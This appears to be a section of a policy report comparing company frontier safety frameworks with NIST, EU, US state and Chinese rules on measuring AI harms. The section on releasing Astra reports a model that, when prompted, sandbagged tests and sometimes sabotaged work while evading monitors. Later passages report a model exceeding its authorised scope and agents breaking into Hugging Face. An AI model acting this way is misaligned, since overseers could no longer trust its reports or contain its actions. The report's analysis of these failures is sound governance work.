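But Microsoft gives almost no rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the filters cut failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff looked at more than 2,000 pictures and found "only a very small number" that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low. If the number was five, for example, the rate would be about 0.25 per cent, and a service producing a million pictures a week would produce about 2,500 that might be harmful. Whether that is acceptable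 depends on how bad the pictures are, and Microsoft made that judgement itself.

### How a capability threshold works

A frontier safety policy starts from a disaster and works back to the model. Take the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The developer describes a route to severe harm. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such route is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, making and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
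2. With safeguards switched off, testers find out whether the model could provide the help that such people lack.
3. Experts judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold, meaning the level of ability at which the danger becomes realistic.
4. If it has, or if they cannot rule it out, the developer puts stronger protections in place. Anthropic's include filters, exemptions only for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the filters.
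5. Senior staff decide whether the protections are good enough to continue training the model, use it inside the company or release it.

The second step can go wrong if testers don't bring out a model's full abilities. The model may then score below a threshold it should have reached, and the threshold offers no protection. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy. In a 2024 entry, the company admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, but thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models.

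The third step is even harder because no score is enough to decide it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its best tests changed so often, and began requiring a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

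Even an exact definition can be hard to apply. One way to meet Anthropic's current research threshold is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress. If progress would otherwise amount to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has clarified or revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under the July wording, a model would not meet this test if it greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

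### A trial with novices

A developer could avoid some of this guesswork by testing what people can do with an AI model. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The success rate was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps novices. The two success rates correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The formula for comparing two groups, which is only rough for such small numbers, gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7.5. The results are therefore consistent with AI making novices less successful, having no effect, or nearly doubling their success rate. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have detected it less than a third of the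 time.

A larger trial would help, but such trials are slow and expensive, and developers had released more capable models by the time this one was published. A group that succeeded in the laboratory would also have more work to do before it had a working weapon. A determined group might have more time and money than the volunteers, or it might fail at a later stage that the trial did not include. A developer has to decide before anyone can resolve these doubts, so it matters a great deal how it acts when the evidence is unclear.

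### Comparing the policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework early in 2026, mainly to explain how it tracks risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of control, and says its practice did not change. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe 2025 versions, and later ones may differ.

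| Company and version | Risks covered | Levels | Evidence | Who decides | What happens on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | High and Critical | Capability tests and expert judgement | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | High: protections before release. Critical: protections during development too |
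| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Two thresholds for weapons, one for each other risk | Tests and written arguments, published in regular Risk Reports | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned protections; delay is compulsory only in certain competitive situations |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Low to critical | Early screening, then deeper tests | Senior executives | More review and protections before release |
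| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research, AI that escapes control | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk | Early-warning tests and a written safety case | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and release only after they approve the safety case |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical | Tests based on threat scenarios | Senior leaders | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: stop development |

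A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases since the version in the table. It has a separate document on legal requirements but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

The policies agree most about biological and chemical weapons. They differ on cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no separate threshold, although its Risk Reports can cover dangers its policy doesn't list. A model might therefore reach the highest level in OpenAI's policy without reaching any threshold in Anthropic's. The same label can also have different meanings. "Critical" in Meta's 2025 policy meant that development should stop, while OpenAI can sell a Critical model if it judges the protections sufficient.

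### Releasing a model above the threshold

OpenAI did this for the first time with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, based on its tests and the opinions of experts, it could no longer rule out a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger monitoring and security. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

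OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added:

- stricter isolation of the model inside the company, and encryption of its saved copies
- a test of the model's behaviour that it had to pass before staff could use it
- training to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk
- monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the released model uses tools

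According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

So a threshold at OpenAI determines how much protection a model needs, and OpenAI can still release a model that crosses one if the protections work. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor and is less likely to exceed its instructions. It also reports that monitoring has become weaker, because Astra is better at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors partly rely on. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes got away with sabotage.

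That does not show that Astra would do so unprompted. But the monitors are meant partly as protection in case OpenAI's more reassuring tests are wrong. The release therefore depends on several imperfect protections and on OpenAI's judgement that they are unlikely to fail at the same time.

### Staying below a threshold

A developer can also conclude that a model is dangerous, but not dangerous enough to prevent its release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could give such help, and it still maintains those protections.

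CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

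The two statements are compatible, because a model can speed up an expert team's work without being able to replace a missing expert. But this is a fine distinction on which to base such a decision. Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 only two weeks earlier, "to better track the threat model of concern". It publishes its changes, so anyone can compare the wordings, but outsiders lack some of the evidence needed to judge Mythos 5 under both.

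### Holding a model back

OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was holding the model back and linked such decisions to needing more time to meet its safety standards.

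If the report is right, this model was stopped because of its behaviour rather than a new level of ability. A policy based only on capability thresholds could miss such a problem, since OpenAI had already released the earlier Astra, which was at the highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI now requires more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

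The early stages matter because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation.

### How the two systems differ

Release reviewers mostly want to know how often something goes wrong, but under a frontier policy even one failure may be too many. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of requests for insulting pictures, a company might accept the one in 1,000 that gets through. The same rate may be far too high for requests for help with a weapon, because an attacker can keep trying, so developers also try to spot and block persistent attackers, and Anthropic wants evidence that its protections are hard to get round reliably.

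The evidence also differs between everyday and catastrophic harms. Everyday harms happen often enough for a company to measure a failure rate and check it against real use. Nobody can measure how often a model leads to a catastrophe that has never happened, so experts have to reason from tests of separate skills. But the numbers in an ordinary review can make the decision look more precise than it is. Microsoft talks of reducing risks to "an acceptable level", but its account of MAI-Image gives no figure for that level, so that decision also depended on expert judgement.

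Frontier policies do not cover most of the harms that companies measure. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* in The Decoder. Fraud, biased decisions and wrong medical advice would probably fail at least one of these criteria, because they existed before AI or do their damage gradually. An assistant that recommended unsafe doses to thousands of people would not reach any threshold in the table. Anthropic deals with such harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

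Whether a company tracks persuasion depends on how it defines severe harm. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI decided it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both include harmful manipulation, so the case for leaving persuasion out is at least open to dispute.

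### Who sets the limits

Critics object that a developer sets its own thresholds, tests its own models, decides whether the models have crossed the thresholds, and can change the rules. Delaying a release loses it money, so it has a reason to be lenient at every stage. One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the 2025 framework's clearer structure and its attention to risks inside the company. But it complained that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

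The sharpest dispute is over Anthropic's promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

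Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and needs time to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, all its relevant competitors can already make such a case and it has to catch up. Both apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, so reaching CB-2 would not be enough. Both also require good evidence about competitors' private work, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information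 to tell whether they apply.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one developer may do little if its rivals continue. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each will stop only when the others do, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause. A firm promise from one company could help break that deadlock, but Anthropic has given up most of its promise.

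In return, Anthropic has committed to publishing more. It issues Risk Reports every three to six months and sets public safety goals, which it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one goal early, after building an automated red-teaming system and comparing its findings with those of people paid to find jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons filters. Such goals let outsiders see whether the company is making progress, but missing one does not oblige it to stop anything.

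Companies have sometimes delayed releases when no prior commitment required it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company called this a precaution, not a response to an incident. In the meantime, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies need to slow down, but that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

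Anthropic's pause came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei hopes that careful companies will push others to match them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate", and that by competing to lead the field it also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. A voluntary pause is evidence that a company will make some sacrifice for safety, but it cannot show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

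OpenAI's leaders have made a similar complaint about acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The company now proposes shared limits on model ability that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. It would set these limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests.

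A shared measure would make it harder for a company to change its own threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

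## How company practice compares with government frameworks

Governments can make OpenAI's rivals accept shared limits, which OpenAI cannot do itself. So far, most have told companies which harms to consider and let them decide how to measure those harms and what result is good enough.

### NIST's voluntary profile

No American company has to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which dates from 2023, or the Generative AI Profile that NIST added in July 2024. In the profile, NIST (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) names twelve risks:

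1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, meaning confident false statements
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm
4. loss of data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally entangled with it
8. damage to information integrity, such as large disinformation campaigns
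9. weaker information security
10. infringement of intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent
12. value chain problems, such as flaws hidden in data or software from a supplier

NIST then suggests actions for dealing with them. These are three of the measurement actions ("GAI" is generative AI):

- "Compile statistics on actual policy violations, take-down requests, and intellectual property infringement"
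- "Measure or estimate environmental impacts (e.g., energy and water consumption)"
- "Avoid extrapolating GAI system performance or capabilities from narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments"

To improve the quality of tests, NIST also suggests that companies estimate the error in each metric, keep the instructions they gave to labellers and red teamers, and check a sample of real traffic by hand for demeaning content. It suggests that they record any risk they cannot measure and explain why. A company that did all this would avoid many of the faults that Wallach and colleagues found in published tests. But NIST does not specify how large the sample should be or how much demeaning content is too much.

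The profile is also becoming outdated. NIST left out risks that lacked evidence in 2024, so its list of twelve does not include losing control of an AI system. It cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. Less than a year later, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer rule out that its AI would give more help than that.

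NIST wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile remains available while NIST revises the framework. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency also published a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A bank or hospital that built its AI programme around the framework therefore has to plan for changes that NIST has not yet specified.

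### The European Union's law and code

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers that come from these models' abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

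A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signing the code has a legal advantage, because regulators presume that a company following it is obeying the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter specifies four systemic risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, offensive cyber abilities, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. The chapter's full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out four steps:

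1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company has written and justified in advance.
4. If they are not, add protections and start again.

A signatory must go through all four steps before release and run lighter tests during development. For the second step, the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Then, before putting the model on the market, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on it. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

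The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

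The Commission used these powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), or on 29 August, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

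The safety chapter covers only the developers of a few advanced models. Its chairs expected it to cover between five and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The chapter does not apply to finished products, so it would not require a business like the invented pharmacy chain to measure how often its assistant gives unsafe advice.

Other parts of the Act do apply to products. Since August 2026, it has required chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to carry labels. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would require much more, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An ordinary deployer may therefore have to label its chatbot more than a year before any AI-specific European rule requires it to measure the chatbot's mistakes.

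### American states and other countries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of the frontier safety policies into law. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

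California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company chooses the thresholds and tests in that framework. A developer with a vague framework therefore has fewer specific commitments to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

The UK has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation. Singapore also relies mostly on voluntary guidance, but it focuses more on finished products. In 2025, its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

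China regulates the content of replies in far more detail. Companies offering generative AI to the public must follow binding measures from 2023, and an accompanying standard lists 31 risks to test for. These include risks familiar elsewhere, such as gender discrimination, but also threats to the state, so a Chinese company's safety test partly checks whether its model censors political content.

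### Comparing the categories of risk

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares the harms that governments and companies name. The eight government policies it covers are two EU laws, Biden's executive order and five Chinese regulations. It also covers 16 policies from nine developers, grouped into 13 sets. These company policies mainly list what customers may not do with a model.

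The researchers read every line themselves rather than use language models, which might invent something. They extracted each risk and merged different wordings of the same idea. For example, OpenAI banned tailored medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it, while Google banned the unlicensed practice of such professions. The researchers classed both as advice in heavily regulated industries. They ended up with 314 detailed risks, which they grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

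The figure of 314 overstates the variety of risks because it counts as separate risks every combination of a privacy violation with a type of data, such as health or location, and every combination of a discriminatory act with a protected characteristic. These combinations account for 132 of the total. The 45 broader categories are a better guide to how much companies and governments agree.

All 13 sets of company policies mentioned privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and other illegal activity. Governments agreed on many of the same subjects. The paper reports seven categories common to the EU, the United States and China but lists ten, including automated decisions, discrimination, privacy violations and advice in regulated industries.

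No company policy mentioned harm to workers' rights or job quality, although the American order did. Only seven of the 13 sets explicitly covered rights such as intellectual property, and six covered AI systems that operate unsafely on their own. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly banned non-consensual nudity. Disrupting social order appeared only in Chinese regulations and the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu.

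Those two companies' policies covered more than 90 per cent of the categories in China's 2023 measures. The gaps included advice in regulated industries. The measures classify medical information as a sensitive use, but under the companies' terms, users bore the risk of inaccurate answers.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that companies, taken together, name more risks than governments do, so governments could add requirements without creating extra work for some companies. This may underestimate the work, because a company can forbid customers to use its model for fraud without testing how often the model helps with fraud. The study also left out frontier safety policies, and it excluded Microsoft's terms as too general, even though Microsoft tests for many harms.

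Since 2024, Trump has revoked the executive order, which was the only policy in the study that named harm to workers. The EU has added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual explicit content or child sexual abuse material, and it applies from 2 December 2026. The EU code also now includes loss of control as one of its four risks, while fewer than half of the company sets covered a similar category.

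### What companies disclose

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies reported about their models' effects on society in 186 reports published when the models were released. It also covers 248 sources from after release, such as academic papers and public rankings, 211 of which came entirely from people outside the companies.

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the treatment of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation. Two people independently scored 390 of the items to check that the scoring was consistent.

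Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. The method explains part of the gap. A developer's report scored 0 on any subject it omitted, whereas the researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was likely to score well on bias. The developers' average is still informative because it is below the score for even a vague mention.

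Labour was the least reported subject. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8 per cent) mentioned the people who label data or moderate content. Outsiders could not supply this information, since they seldom know whom a developer hired or how much it paid them.

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models sampled from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 sampled from the same quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Many developers that had shown they could report energy use or emissions therefore stopped doing so.

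Interviews with ten people at companies and non-profit developers suggest why some harms get more attention than others. One said companies reported nothing about the environment because it had become "a touchy subject" and they wanted to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got more attention, partly because an offensive reply can embarrass a company and is easier to measure.

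Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are, and few participants came from outside Europe and North America. The researchers also scored how much detail a report contained, not how good the evaluation was, so a detailed report of a poor test could score 3. A company that reported no test may still have run one and kept the result private.

### Where the frameworks and tests differ

The table compares the two frameworks with what large developers usually test or report and with their frontier safety policies. "If systemic" means that the EU code does not name the harm, but a signatory should consider it if it could cause damage on a large enough scale.

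| Harm | NIST's profile | EU code | Companies' routine tests | Frontier safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Named | Specified | Regular tests | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Specified | Regular tests | Mostly covered |
| AI escaping human control | Not named | Specified | Growing number of tests on agents | Covered by some |
| Manipulation | Partly, through disinformation and emotional entanglement | Specified | Some tests of influence campaigns and emotional reliance | Covered by some |
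| False or unsafe advice | Named | If systemic | Tests of facts and health answers | Not covered |
| Suicide and self-harm | Named | If systemic | Detailed tests, including long conversations | Not covered |
| Worse treatment of some groups | Named | If systemic | Some tests, unevenly reported | Not covered |
| Homogenisation | Named | If systemic | Little published | Not covered |
| Copying protected work | Named | Separate copyright chapter | Some tests, few published rates | Not covered |
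| Environmental damage | Named | Energy use, in the transparency chapter | Seldom reported | Not covered |
| Harm to data workers | Brief suggestions | Not specified | Seldom reported | Not covered |

Frontier safety policies match the EU code far better than NIST's profile. The policies and the code both start from large, sudden disasters, while most of NIST's twelve risks could arise in an ordinary product. A developer could follow the code's safety chapter carefully and still know little about how well its model serves people who speak a minority language.

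The harms that companies seldom measure are ones that testers cannot find by reading one reply at a time. The clearest example is homogenisation, which can mean that a model's outputs are too alike or that many organisations rely on the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about one good applicant in 100,000, but if they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, all five reject one in ten. Each lender's failure rate is 10 per cent either way, so no lender could discover the problem by testing only its own system.

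A model's replies don't show environmental damage or working conditions, so a company would have to get those figures from data centres and contractors. One person told Reuel and colleagues that some suppliers of computing power will not disclose a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to work out how polluting the local electricity is. NIST suggests assessing the health of workers who see violent or sexual material during a model's training and maintenance. Few of the many companies that rely on this work mention it.

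Intellectual property harms are easier to test for. Microsoft's 2023 pipeline measured how often models reproduced songs, books and news, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why companies don't publish these rates. They may fear that a published rate would help someone sue them. European law requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but neither shows how often a model copies a protected work.

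On other harms, large developers test in more detail than the frameworks require. For example, NIST recommends red teaming for prompt injection without specifying how many attempts to allow, while OpenAI reports how success rates vary with the number of attempts. Some developers also score long conversations, replay real conversations before releasing a model, or report needless refusals. The EU code touches on refusals only in its introductory principles, which encourage protecting against biological weapons without unduly restricting useful medical research.

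The richest companies publish this detail mostly by choice, and they can stop, as they did with environmental reporting. Smaller developers and most deployers publish much less.

### Measurement without a passing score

NIST, the EU code and SB 53 all leave the decisive choices to the company. NIST suggests several definitions of fairness, which can produce different results for the same system. Signatories to the EU code must justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but two companies could justify different ones. Neither NIST's framework nor the EU code sets a failure rate at which a company must withhold a model.

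These choices can change a result, as Wan and colleagues found when they scored the same replies in eight ways. Two developers with equally safe models could both follow an instruction to "perform red teaming" and report rates that differ by a factor of four.

China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets more specific requirements. A company that checks replies by hand must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the replies must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

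A fixed score makes companies easier to compare, but this one also has drawbacks. A service can pass with a 10 per cent failure rate, whether the failures are rude replies or dangerous ones. A service with a true failure rate of 11 per cent would still pass by chance about one time in six. Companies also write many of the questions themselves, so the same score may be much easier to get at one company than at another. Some red teamers in China told Ren and colleagues that they had already seen testing become just a way to satisfy a regulator.

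American businesses have argued for flexibility. In February 2026, nine trade associations, including those for bankers and software companies, urged the government to keep the core of NIST's framework when revising it. They called the framework "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based" in a letter quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They also valued a common language that works in different countries.

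Companies' argument against mandating specific tests has merit, although they have an obvious interest in avoiding strict rules. A bank's assistant and an image generator need different tests. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and a law that named one in 2024 might now require companies to run a test that every new model passes. The EU code instead calls for "state of the art" methods and allows alternatives that a company can show are at least as good.

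Flexible rules work only if the regulator can recognise a weak test. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people. Without enough experts, officials may accept a long document in place of good evidence. One person told Reuel and colleagues that companies often evaluate only what regulation forces them to. If that is right, companies will probably choose the cheapest test that satisfies the rule.

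Governments could get much of the benefit of both approaches by standardising what companies report instead of the score they must reach. A rule could require each published rate to come with the definition of the harm, the number of cases and attempts, the margin of error, and whether the safeguards were on. Companies could still invent better tests, and outsiders could tell when two rates were not comparable. For a few common harms, governments could add a shared test with hidden questions.

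NIST may be moving towards shared tests. In July 2026, it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers cannot see the data beforehand, they will find it harder to train a model for the test.

### Checks by outsiders

Outside checks can make up for some weaknesses in company testing, but only if the evaluators have enough access. The EU code requires developers to get independent external evaluations of models with systemic risk, unless the new model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons.

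The Commission doesn't want to rely only on evaluators that developers choose. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure test environments and has been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A regulator that can test models and act on the results has much more influence than one that only reads companies' reports.

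The EU code's chairs cite the UK's institute as an example to follow in hiring. It pays technical staff more than is usual in government and has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it has no regulation to enforce and relies on developers' cooperation, so a developer can limit what the institute can examine or release a model despite the institute's concerns.

In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American equivalent, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST later dropped "safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 members, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. The consortium's six new task groups will still work on subjects such as testing, risks, bias, and chemical and biological security. NIST has not published records of what the consortium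 achieved before the change, so the effect of the new name is hard to judge.

Developers also bring in private evaluators, such as Apollo Research. These groups have specialist skills, but the developer usually decides how long they can test, which version of the model they get and whether they can switch off the safeguards. They also tend to study the dangers that frontier safety policies already cover. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with the UK institute, METR and Apollo because these dealt with subjects such as biological weapons rather than bias, labour or the environment. More outside testing of this kind would therefore add little to the neglected rows of the table.

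An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company did what it claimed, for example by looking at its records. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, only that large developers describe how they use outside evaluators.

The White House has encouraged audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, the Associated Press reported. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but nobody can enforce it in court.

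Even a strict auditor who checks a company against its own policy may confirm that staff ran every promised test without asking whether those tests measured the right harm. Financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that define revenue and debt, but AI auditors have few comparable rules for what counts as an unsafe reply, how many replies to test or how to correct a model judge's mistakes.
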